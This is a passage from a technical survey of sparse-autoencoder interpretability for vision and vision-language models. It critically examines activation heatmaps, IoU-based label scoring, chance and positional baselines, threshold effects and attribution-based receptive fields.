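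This analysis does not produce a heatmap of "left of", because Naghashyar and colleagues used SAEs trained only on text tokens. Their interventions also left the image tokens unchanged, and they calculated "visual energy", their measure for finding features active on questions about images, from text tokens. Their heatmaps are for attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention. One head in layer 13 repeatedly attended to the relevant objects in questions about what is on top of what. Its heatmap shows which image tokens the head attends to, not where an SAE feature is active.

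A feature active on image tokens from the left side of a picture would produce a heatmap, but it might represent only position. Suppose a photograph has a cat in the left half and a basket in the right half, and the question is whether the cat is left of the basket. The table shows how four hypothetical features would respond to changes in the photograph or the question.

| What the feature represents | Swap the cat and the basket | Move both into the right half, in the same order | Ask about colour instead |
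|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is left of the basket | Becomes inactive | Stays active | May become inactive |
| A cat is in the left half | Becomes inactive | Becomes inactive | Stays active |
| This token is on the left | Stays active | Stays active | Stays active |
| The question is about left and right | Stays active | Stays active | Becomes inactive |

Swapping the objects can't show whether a feature represents their relation or a cat in a particular place, so the researcher also has to move the pair together. The experiments by Naghashyar and colleagues don't settle whether their "left of" feature represents the relation in the picture or the topic of the question, because removing either kind of feature could make the model's answers worse.

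### Token counts and vector lengths

An image usually contributes many more tokens than the question about it. Naghashyar and colleagues used 28.4 million image tokens and 3.2 million text tokens, or about nine to one. If every token counts equally, training adapts the dictionary mainly to images. Rajaram and colleagues balanced the two kinds because they wanted features for both. A researcher studying only image regions could leave out the text tokens, but would then have no text examples to help label the features.

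Naghashyar and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different mixtures of text and image tokens by the fraction of variance they failed to reconstruct. Averaged over the layers, this fraction was 0.005 for text tokens, 0.037 for image tokens and 0.032 for both. The comparison favours text tokens because all three started from a dictionary for text. SAEs trained on both from random starting values did worse, at 0.050. Training on image tokens also turned the feature directions far from their starting points in early layers, but less so in later ones. The researchers therefore used only text tokens in their search for spatial features.

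The loss also gives more weight to longer vectors. Suppose image tokens have three times the norm (length) of text tokens, and the SAE's reconstruction error is 10% of the norm for both. The squared error is then nine times as large for an image token. With nine image tokens for every text token, images account for 81/82 of the total error. Even with equal numbers of image and text tokens, images would contribute nine times as much error as text. Dividing every vector by the same constant wouldn't change this ratio. Scaling each vector to the same length would remove this imbalance, but would discard any information that the length carries. Even among image tokens, a few background patches with unusually long vectors can have a large influence on the dictionary.

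Vector length also affects which features appear on the heatmap. In the earlier toy example, the sparsity penalty lowered both active features by 0.05, which was 2.5% of the value for fur but 17% for edge. On a token with a shorter vector, the same penalty could reduce a feature to zero even if the token contained the same mixture of concepts. A dark area on the heatmap may therefore reflect short vectors rather than a missing concept.

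TopK has no such penalty, but it keeps the k highest features on every token, even a token for a blank wall. On a crowded patch, it sets a feature just below the cutoff to zero, although it might have kept that feature on a simpler patch.

The number of features active per token also changes what a heatmap means. Zhang and colleagues' SAE for a larger LLaVA-NeXT keeps 256 features per token, while Rajaram and colleagues' SAE averages 5. Over 576 image tokens, the first SAE produces 147,456 nonzero values and the second produces 2,880, if its average holds for image tokens. Being active in a region is a much stricter condition for a feature when an average of only 5 are active per token.

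### Dictionary size, dead features and training images

Pach and colleagues studied how the size of the dictionary affects its features. They scored each feature by how similar the images that activate it are:

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a^k_n\, \tilde a^k_m}$$

Here ã is the activation of feature k on an image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the dataset, and s is the similarity of two images, measured with DINOv2. A score near 1 means the feature is active on images that DINOv2 encodes similarly. In a survey, people compared two sets of images and chose the higher-scoring set as more focused on a single concept in 82.8% of cases.

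In one type of SAE, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer, when the dictionary had as many features as the original vector had numbers. With 64 times as many features, the best one scored 1.00 at every layer. This is weaker evidence for large dictionaries than it seems, because a larger dictionary has more chances to include one very consistent feature. A feature that is active on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Allowing fewer features to be active at once also raised the scores.

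Pach and colleagues also tried Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on its own. These generally scored higher at small dictionary sizes but reconstructed the vectors slightly less accurately.

*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) instead trains a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, so that features for trucks and jeeps can form a group for vehicles. The second SAE's inputs are feature directions, so it doesn't directly assign a value to each image token. To make a heatmap for "vehicle", one would have to combine the heatmaps of the group's features or compare the group's direction with every token.

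Some features in a dictionary are dead, meaning they are never active. With ReLU, a feature receives no training signal from inputs on which it is inactive, so a dead feature tends to stay dead. Rajaram and colleagues increased the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training, as did Olson and colleagues, who did so to reduce the number of dead features. If the only feature that could have represented a concept is dead, the concept gets no heatmap of its own, even if the model represents it clearly.

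In PatchSAE, many of the features that were rarely and weakly active, and whose examples came from a wide range of classes, had no clear interpretation. A heatmap of such a feature may still highlight a well-defined image region, even though the feature's meaning is unclear.

The training images also determine which concepts get a feature. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE only on ImageNet, but many features kept the same meaning on other datasets. When a dataset didn't contain a feature's concept, the feature activated weakly or its top images had no clear theme.

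Olson and colleagues tested how an SAE handles new kinds of images by training a simple classifier on its features instead of DINOv2's original vectors. Accuracy rose slightly on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 83.2% to 83.8%, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes. Pencil sketches didn't show this loss, so the SAE's training only on photographs doesn't fully explain it. Still, an SAE that works well on one kind of image can lose useful information about another, so researchers should check reconstruction on the images they plan to explain.

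### Reading neurons without an SAE

An SAE is worth training only if its features are more useful than the network's own neurons. Rajaram and colleagues' raters found SAE features in LLaVA-NeXT only slightly easier to interpret than neurons, although the neurons included far more that responded only to text. SAE features were also better for reconstructing the image directions used to change the model's descriptions.

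Pach and colleagues report a much larger advantage: no original neuron in their CLIP layers scores above 0.01. But their score puts neurons at a disadvantage, because an original neuron has some value on almost every image, and rescaling turns most of these values into middling positive weights. The score then approaches the average similarity among all the images, even if the images that activate the neuron most strongly have something in common.

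Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped make the case for superposition but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. He argues that the Inception neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both share. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls his argument a working hypothesis and says that the figures depend on how weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives his estimate for an older model, GPT-2 XL, as about 70% of 500 sampled neurons, compared with 1.7% of the model's neurons in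 2023. The blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly to measure improvement. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. If Cammarata is right, researchers could draw heatmaps of neurons without training an SAE, but they would still have to test which pixels activate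 each neuron and whether the neuron affects the answer.

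## Turning an activation map into a labelled region, and scoring it

Because a dictionary with more than a hundred thousand features is too large to inspect by hand, Zhang and colleagues automated the work. They use one model to name the part of the image where a feature fires, and other models to outline everything in the image that fits the name. The feature's score is the overlap between the outline and the area where the feature fires. A high score can mean that the feature corresponds to a region people can name, but it can also have other causes, such as the feature firing over a large area.

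### From a feature to a name and an outline

Zhang and colleagues trained their main SAE at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, on about 779,000 examples from the model's own fine-tuning data. Their pipeline then takes a feature through seven steps:

1. Run 46,684 images through the model and the SAE, and average the feature's value over the 576 tokens of each base image.
2. Keep the five images with the highest averages.
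3. In each of the five, black out everything except the most active patches.
4. Show the masked images to a larger vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, and ask what the visible parts have in common.
5. Have a small language model shorten the answer to a label, such as "train tracks".
6. Give the label and the original images to Grounding DINO, which finds boxes around things that match a phrase, and to SAM, which traces their outlines. Merge the outlines into one mask.
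7. Compute the IoU between this mask and the feature's active region, and average it over the five images.

In one example, a feature gets the label "railway tracks", and its active region overlaps the outlined tracks with an IoU of 0.69.

Step 4 removes some features from the comparison, because Zhang and colleagues told the labelling model to give no description for features that showed only a few scattered spots. If the reported averages leave out unlabelled features, they mainly describe features with compact regions. Measures of how much of the image a feature covers, and in how many pieces, don't need a label, so they could include the unlabelled features too.

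The blacked-out patches can also hide what the feature responds to. For the "despair" feature that Han and colleagues found in CLIP, the labelling model would have been shown a patch of floor without the spilled pills or the frowning face. It might have output the label "floor", and the outline of the floor might have matched the active region well.

### What Zhang and colleagues found

Over a subset of 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues replaced the top five images with five random ones, which gave 0.005. If the outline and the active region have the same area, an IoU of 0.20 means a third of each overlaps the other. The score is also 0.20 if the feature fires on a fifth of the object and nowhere else, or if it fires on the whole object plus surroundings four times as large.

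Another language model sorted the labels into six types. The table gives the results for each type, along with two other measures. The CLIP score is the similarity between the label and the image, as computed by a CLIP model, with the value for random images in brackets. The agreement scores are the share of cases in which GPT-4o or a human expert judged that the label fitted the highlighted region.

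| Type of label | IoU | CLIP score | GPT-4o agreement | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 (18.1) | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 (18.2) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 (18.1) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 (18.1) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 (18.4) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 (19.6) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 23.6 (18.2) | 0.89 | 0.75 |

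Materials may score highest because they tend to fill more of a picture than lamps or wings do, which makes overlap easier. But the human experts also agreed most often with the material labels, so those labels may be better. The low IoU for colour could come from the outlining step, because Grounding DINO detects objects and a phrase like "bright green" doesn't name one.

GPT-4o gave higher scores than the human experts for every type except objects. The human figures come from 60 labels, each judged by two experts, so the 0.60 for colour is probably based on about 20 judgements. Agreement can be high even when IoU is low. Zhang and colleagues show a feature labelled "street lamps and signs" with an IoU of 0.17, and argue that such labels still describe the active regions correctly. That may be true, but it supports the label only as a description of where the feature fired in those five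 images.

The CLIP score compares the label with the whole image, so it doesn't test location. InstructBLIP, whose image tokens don't correspond to particular places in the image, scored 28.0, higher than LLaVA-NeXT at any layer that Zhang and colleagues tested.

To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues trained separate SAEs at layers 8, 25 and 32 and analysed 100 features. The IoU was 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40, which they see as a sign that features become easier to interpret with depth. However, layer 25 scored only 0.20 in the main experiment, and that difference of 0.11 is slightly larger than the 0.10 between layers 8 and 32. The choice of SAE and features seems to affect the score as much as depth does. Layer 32 is also the language model's last layer. If the SAE is applied to that layer's output, no later attention step could carry information from the image tokens to the answer, so the best-scoring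 features would have no effect on the answer.

In a further test on Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang and colleagues report an IoU of 26.67, compared with 0.06 for random images (both presumably percentages). The choice of vision encoder may also matter a great deal. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that, with one language model, localisation accuracy was 0.93 for DINOv2 and 0.20 for CLIP.

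### Where IoU scoring came from

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of scoring a network's units by how well they outline objects. They studied convolutional image classifiers, an older design in which each unit produces a map over the image, much like a feature's activation map. They compared each unit's map with outlines from a large collection of labelled images, covering 1,197 concepts of the same six types that Zhang and colleagues later used.

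For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceeded across all images and positions. They enlarged the map to the size of the image, kept the area above the threshold, and computed

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where M is the area in image x where unit k is above its threshold, and L is the labelled area of concept c. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

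This IoU is much harder to raise than the IoU in Zhang and colleagues' pipeline, because it sums intersections and unions over a whole dataset. Suppose 100 photographs each contain a cat that covers 60 tokens. A feature fires on 50 of those tokens in five photographs and nowhere in the other 95. Its average IoU over its top five images is 50/60, or 0.83, but its IoU over all 100 photographs is 250/6,000, or 0.04. The feature is active only on cats but misses most of them, which you can't see from the top five images alone.

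*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that few units pass it even in the network that Bau and colleagues found most interpretable. Scores are low partly because of the activation threshold. If a unit can be active on only 0.5% of the area and a concept covers 10%, even one that fires only on that concept can score at most about 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular unit detects lamps.

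Human raters also checked the labels by looking at 15 images for each unit, with the unit's most active regions highlighted. Among units that people had found interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels at the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. At its first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

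Bau and colleagues chose labels from a fixed list, so a unit that matched a concept outside the list scored poorly. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit by having a model write the label, but that label depends on the region it is supposed to explain.

### A label tested on its own region

Suppose a feature has no meaning and fires on an arbitrary block of 100 tokens in each of five living-room photographs. By chance, 80 of the tokens in each block lie on the sofa, which covers 250 tokens in each picture. Because the block is mostly upholstery, the labelling model outputs "sofa"; it would have output "carpet" if the block had landed there. SAM then outlines the sofa, and the IoU is 80/(100 + 250 − 80), or 0.30, which is above the average in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment.

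This is an extreme case, since a feature that fired at random would rarely land on the same kind of thing in five pictures, and the labelling model can leave a feature unlabelled. But it shows that because the model chooses a name to fit the region, even a meaningless feature could score reasonably well.

One remedy is to label the feature on some images and score it on others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend this separation for any test of a label. For the "railway tracks" feature, a researcher would collect new photographs of tracks without looking at the feature's values, outline the tracks, and then check where the feature fires. The test set should also include pictures without tracks, since a feature that fires just as strongly on fences needs a different label.

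Cunningham and colleagues found that their labels for language model features scored significantly lower when tested only on random pieces of text than on a mixture that included the most activating ones. SAE features still did better than the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the mixed test exaggerated the quality of the labels but did not account for all of the SAE features' advantage.

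Asking people whether a label fits the active region has a related weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate it with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. If raters see only those three pictures, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because all three show animals. IoU over all six pictures is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so the right label scores highest.

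To test this more generally, they took correct labels, either deleted half of them or added wrong ones, and checked whether each measure went down. Five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU. Measures based only on highly active inputs failed. The agreement scores from Zhang and colleagues are of this kind, so they can't rule out labels that are too general.

The good result for IoU doesn't fully carry over to a score computed from only the top five images. If a feature fires on any fur, but its top five images all happen to show cats, the label "cat" would match the active regions almost perfectly. Only photographs of dogs and rabbits, where the feature also fires, would show that the label is too narrow.

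Steering also avoids the circularity, because the researcher changes the feature and labels it from the resulting text, without using the active region.

### How much overlap comes from size and position

Random images make a weak baseline because the IoU would be close to zero even for a feature whose match with its top images was a coincidence. The main SAE keeps 256 of its 131,072 features at each token, so an average feature is active on only about one of an image's 576 tokens. A random photograph is also unlikely to show railway tracks.

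A fairer comparison starts from the size of the two regions. If the active region covers a fraction a of the image, the outline covers a fraction b, and neither has anything to do with the other, their overlap is on average ab, which gives an IoU of roughly

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{chance}} \approx \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}$$

Two regions that each cover 5% of the image would score about 0.03 by chance. If each covered a third, they would score 0.20, which is Zhang and colleagues' average. An IoU of 0.20 is therefore more impressive for a small object than for a large one, so researchers should report both areas with the score.

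Ranking images by mean activation worsens this problem because, as with PatchSAE, it favours close-ups. If a cat in a close-up covers 300 of the 576 tokens, an unrelated region of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.35 with the cat by chance. Ranking by the highest single activation would avoid this preference but might select images where the feature fires on one odd patch.

Objects also tend to appear in predictable places. To measure how much this contributes to the score, a researcher can score the feature's map from one top image against the outline in another. If the correct pairs average 0.20 and the mismatched pairs 0.15, most of the score comes from the typical size and position of the regions. This control takes little extra compute because it reuses maps and outlines that the pipeline has already produced.

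An even simpler baseline ignores the feature and puts a blob in the middle of every image. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for an image M pixels wide and high:

$$C_{i,j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(i-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(j-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The value is close to 1 at the centre and falls toward the edges at a rate set by σ, which the paper sets to a quarter of M. On LLaVA's 24 by 24 token grid, M would be 24 and σ would be 6. For a fair comparison, the researcher should keep as many central tokens as the feature has active tokens.

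In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) compared this baseline with class activation mapping (CAM), which highlights the parts of an image that support a classifier's decision. They drew a box around the largest highlighted area and counted it as correct if its IoU with the object's true box was at least 0.5. On ImageNet, CAM succeeded on 63.5% of images and the central blob on 52.5%. On a set of bird photographs, the figures were 68.8% and 59.7%. CAM did better on both, but someone who saw only the 63.5% would overestimate how much of CAM's success depends on the classifier. Choe and colleagues did not test SAE features, but the objects in ImageNet would be just as central for an SAE.

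A central blob is too weak a baseline for things that usually appear elsewhere. Sky is at the top of most photographs, and railway tracks tend to run along the bottom. For such labels, the researcher can average the object's outlines from other images and highlight the tokens it covers most often. If this average mask scores 0.60 for railway tracks, a feature that scores 0.69 is only a small improvement.

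These position baselines don't test whether the SAE has found special directions in the model's activations. To test that, a researcher can replace the feature's direction with a random one, set a threshold so that it fires on the same number of tokens, and repeat the whole pipeline. The labelling step has to be repeated too, so that the random direction can also be given a label.

Bau and colleagues ran a version of this test on 256 units of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They rotated the layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the original units aligned with concepts more than chance would explain. However, about a fifth as many concepts still had a match among the random mixtures, so a match above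 the 0.04 cut-off doesn't prove much about a single unit.

The most demanding control trains an SAE on a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for text, using Pythia language models of many sizes. In many settings, automatic labels for the SAE features scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison, in which the trained model's labels scored only slightly higher. The trained model did much better on most tests with known answers, such as predicting a labelled property of a text from a few features. Good label scores alone are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

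These results come from text, but the same problem is likely with images. Even in an untrained vision encoder, the vector for a patch starts out as a mixture of its pixel values, and the residual stream carries it forward. An SAE trained on such an encoder could pick out green or dark patches without any learned concept of grass or shadow. Its heatmaps for green patches would cover lawns neatly, the labelling model would answer "grass", and the IoU could be high. This control is therefore most important for colour and texture features.

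### The limits of the grid

Even a perfect feature can't always reach an IoU of 1, because image tokens are square blocks. Suppose an object is a 30-pixel square whose upper left corner lies exactly on the corner of a token, and the feature fires on every token that the object touches. With 14-pixel tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, the object touches three tokens in each direction. The active region is then 42 pixels wide, and the score is

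$$\frac{30^2}{42^2} = \frac{900}{1764} = 0.51$$

With 28-pixel tokens, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the object touches two tokens in each direction. The active region is 56 by 56 pixels, so the score drops to 900/3,136, or 0.29. All these sizes are measured on the resized image that the encoder receives.

The highest possible score also depends on the square's exact position. If the square moves up and left by one pixel, it touches four of the 14-pixel tokens in each direction, and the limit falls from 0.51 to 0.29. A 300-pixel square in the original position could reach 0.95 with either token size. Thin objects are affected most. A lamp post 5 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall, with its corner on a token corner, could reach at most 0.35 with 14-pixel tokens and 0.17 with 28-pixel ones. This may partly explain the low score of Zhang and colleagues' "street lamps and signs" feature.

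If only tokens that lie at least half inside the object are counted, the region for the 30-pixel square is 28 pixels wide with either token size, and the limit rises to 784/900, or 0.87. But a feature would then lose points for also firing on the tokens along the edge, where part of the object is visible.

One solution is to convert the outline into tokens by a stated rule before computing the IoU, so that a perfect match scores 1. Another is to report each feature's score alongside the highest score the grid allows. Otherwise, a comparison between LLaVA and Qwen features could mainly reflect token size, and the difference between lamps and materials could come partly from their shapes.

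### One map, several scores

Before computing an IoU, a researcher has to decide which activation values count as active. Zhang and colleagues convert the map into a binary mask but don't give a numerical threshold. Zero seems a natural threshold for an SAE, which already sets most values to zero, but weak values around an object can then count as much as strong ones on it.

Suppose a cat covers 60 tokens. A feature has the value 10 on the 20 tokens of the cat's face, 4 on 30 tokens of its body and 0 on the remaining 10. The feature also has the value 1 on 40 tokens of the sofa.

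| What counts as active | Active tokens | Of these, on the cat | IoU with the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 90 | 50 | 0.50 |
| At least 30% of the maximum | 50 | 50 | 0.83 |
| At least 50% of the maximum | 20 | 20 | 0.33 |

The threshold can also change the label. If the researcher blacks out everything below 50% of the maximum, the labelling model receives only faces and may output "cat face". With that label, SAM outlines the face and the IoU becomes 1. The same activation map could therefore be scored as a mediocre cat feature or a perfect face feature.

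The best threshold varies between images, as *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) found with heatmaps for radar images. It got a good box around an object at 45% of the heatmap's maximum. At 30% the box included too much background, and above 45% it cut off part of the object.

A fixed threshold can make new methods look better than they are. After CAM, several methods reported better object localisation on ImageNet, partly because they spread the highlighted area over more of the object. When Choe and colleagues gave every method its own best threshold and the same labelled images for tuning, none of the five newer methods beat CAM on ImageNet by more than 0.3 percentage points on average.

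They recommend a measure that covers all thresholds at once. For each threshold τ, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold step by step gives

$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\bigl(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\bigr)$$

For the cat example on a grid of 576 tokens, the face adds 0.33 and the body 0.50, both with a precision of 1. The weak values on the sofa add nothing, since they cover no more of the cat. The last 10 cat tokens are highlighted only when the whole image is, at a precision of 0.10, so they add 0.02. The total of 0.85 doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but it does depend on the label and the size of the object, so it needs the same baselines as IoU.

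### Why similar images don't show location

The monosemanticity score from Pach and colleagues compares whole images using only one value per image for each feature, so it does not record which patches were active.

Suppose one feature fires on the cat in every photograph of a cat on a sofa, and another fires with the same overall strength on the wall above the sofa. Both get the same score, because the score does not depend on where in the image a feature fires. Randomly shuffling a feature's activation map within each image would not change its score either. A high score means that the images resemble each other, which could be due to the cat, the sofa or the style of the photograph.

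The user study behind the score has the same limit, because participants compared sets of images, not the regions where a feature fired. They agreed with the score in 56.6% of cases when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and in all cases when the scores differed by more than 0.8. This strongly supports the score as a measure of how similar the images in a set look to people.

For an SAE that gives a value to every patch, a researcher could cut out the active regions and compare those instead. The wall feature and the cat feature would then have different cut-outs, and a shuffled map would produce a jumble of fragments. This score would test whether a feature fires on parts of images that look alike, and it wouldn't require a name or an outline. It wouldn't show whether the pixels in those parts make the feature fire.

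## Where a feature fires and which pixels make it fire

To find the pixels that make a feature fire, a researcher has to trace the information in the token back through every attention step to the image. In a late layer, that information can come from a different part of the image than the token's own patch.

### How a wall token can signal a cat

A simplified version of the cat photograph has three patches, showing a wall, a cat and a sofa. Each patch's token holds two numbers. The first measures how much of a cat the patch's own pixels show, and the second represents the information about cats that attention adds. At the start, the cat token is (4, 0) and the other two are (0, 0).

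In one attention step, each token scores all three tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. The step then averages the tokens' first numbers using these weights and adds the result to the receiving token's second number. A feature takes the second number and subtracts a threshold of 1.

| Token | Its scores for wall, cat, sofa | Weight on the cat | Added to its second number | Feature value |
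|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0, 2, 0 | 0.79 | 3.15 | 2.15 |
| Cat | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Sofa | 0, 1, 0 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 1.30 |

The feature's heatmap is brightest on the wall and nearly dark on the cat, although all the information about cats came from the cat patch. Replacing the cat with a grey square reduces the feature's activation to zero everywhere.

The wall's pixels may also affect the feature's value at the wall token, because they can help determine that token's attention scores. If greying out the wall made those scores equal, the value would fall from 2.15 to 0.33, but if the scores depended only on the token's position, the value would not change. A patch can therefore affect a feature by supplying content or by changing the attention scores.

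Real encoders repeat this step many times, but the residual stream also carries each patch's content forward. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports that a patch's final vector still depends mainly on that patch and only slightly on others, with a wider spread in larger models. This result applies to the whole vector, but a single feature uses only one direction in it and can still depend on distant patches.

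### The effective receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that could influence it. In a vision transformer this is the whole image from the first layer on, so it can't show which regions matter to the unit. The *effective receptive field* (ERF) describes how much each part contributes. For an SAE feature, it is the map of attribution scores that defines the evidence region. Han and colleagues compute it for the feature's value at one token in one image, so a feature that fires on two cats can have a different ERF for each. With 224-pixel images and 14-pixel patches, the map has 256 scores, one per patch.

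Han and colleagues compared four ways to compute the scores. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the feature's value would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, argue that the gradient describes a transformer's behavior only near the current input, so it is an unreliable guide to what each part of the input contributes.

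Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a blank one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_p}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the image, x′ is the blank image, p is a pixel and z is the value of feature k. KernelSHAP instead hides many different sets of patches and estimates how much each patch adds to z, on average, when it joins the visible patches.

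The fourth method, *AttnLRP* (2024), extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to attention. LRP starts with the feature's value and passes it backward one layer at a time. Each input gets credit in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

In this formula, z with two subscripts is the amount that input i adds to output j, and R is the credit. Attention multiplies weights by content, and AttnLRP splits the credit equally between the two. It then passes the weights' half back to the tokens that determined the weights.

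### CaFE and the spilled pills

Han and colleagues call their procedure Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). They trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer of the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder on 500 million ImageNet patches. To explain a feature, they attributed its activation to the input patches by working backward through the SAE's encoder and then through CLIP.

The researchers used this method to trace the "despair" feature from the floor to the spilled pills. In another case, the activation map suggested a feature for open mouths, but the ERF also included the eyes and nose, so they labelled it "roaring face". The activation map was in roughly the right place but left out some of the pixels that made the feature fire.

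They ran insertion tests to check the attributions. They started with a blank image, restored the original patches in order of their scores, and recorded how quickly the feature's value recovered. Suppose an image has four patches, two showing a cat, one a wall and one a sofa. A feature has the value 6 on the full image and fires most on the wall patch. If the ERF ranks the cat patches first, the values might be 0, 5, 6, 6 and 6 as the patches return. If a ranking by activation puts the wall and sofa first, they might be 0, 0, 0, 5 and 6. The averages are 4.6 and 2.2, or 77% and 37% of the full value. These averages are a simple version of the area under the insertion curve.

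In the real tests, ERF rankings recovered the features' values much faster than activation rankings did, and AttnLRP worked best. The improvement was modest for features that already fired on the patches that activate them. Han and colleagues plotted these results as curves but did not list the numbers. Because the test changes the image and measures the feature's response, it is stronger evidence than a map that looks sensible. It shows only that the top patches are enough to activate the feature. Removing those patches from the full photograph would test whether the feature also needs them.

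In the hand count of the first 100 features at each layer, the few mismatches before layer 9 were all features of the class token. The mismatch rate peaked at about 14% at layer 22, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 22%.

That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and these features weren't drawn at random. The early features in a Matryoshka dictionary have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which favours broad features. If Han and colleagues kept the dictionary's order, their sample has a higher proportion of broad features than the full dictionary. Broad features may be more likely to depend on distant context, in which case 14% would be too high for the full dictionary. Dependence on distant context isn't limited to the first hundred features, though, since "Despair" is number 6,824.

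The result matters for vision-language models because LLaVA-1.5 takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer of a similar CLIP encoder. Some of the information in those tokens has probably moved away from the pixels it came from before it reaches the language model.

### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a more regular mismatch in DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features and ranked the features by how much each contributed to a simple classifier's decisions. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal.

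Fel and colleagues masked parts of the image to see what one of these "Elsewhere" features depended on. The feature stopped firing when they covered the animal, even though it looks like a background detector. They interpret it as meaning roughly "the object is in this picture, but not here".

The masking supports the claim that the animal causes the feature to fire. It is less certain that the feature means "not here", because DINOv2 might copy information about the animal into the background tokens, where the SAE learns a separate feature for the copy. Fel and colleagues show selected examples and don't count how often masking the object stops such a feature from firing.

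The labelling pipeline could go wrong on such a feature in the same way as on "despair". If the feature's top images all showed rabbits on lawns, it might get the label "grass" and a high IoU.

### From CaFE to iERF

In 2026, Kim and colleagues from the same research group made CaFE part of a larger framework. They pair the vector at each position with its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), the map of evidence for that vector in that image. They then interpret a feature using these maps rather than the patches where it is most active. CaFE now stands for Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They say the framework offers plausible explanations rather than formal proof of causes, which better describes what attribution can establish.

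One of their examples is feature 14 at layer 22, which they label "three". Its most active patches seem arbitrary. The iERFs highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. These regions share the number three but no single object, so the label is much easier to find from the iERFs than from the patches alone. But a few chosen images can't establish that the feature responds to the number of objects. A researcher would also need to test it on pictures of two and four objects, and on pictures of three objects that vary in type and layout.

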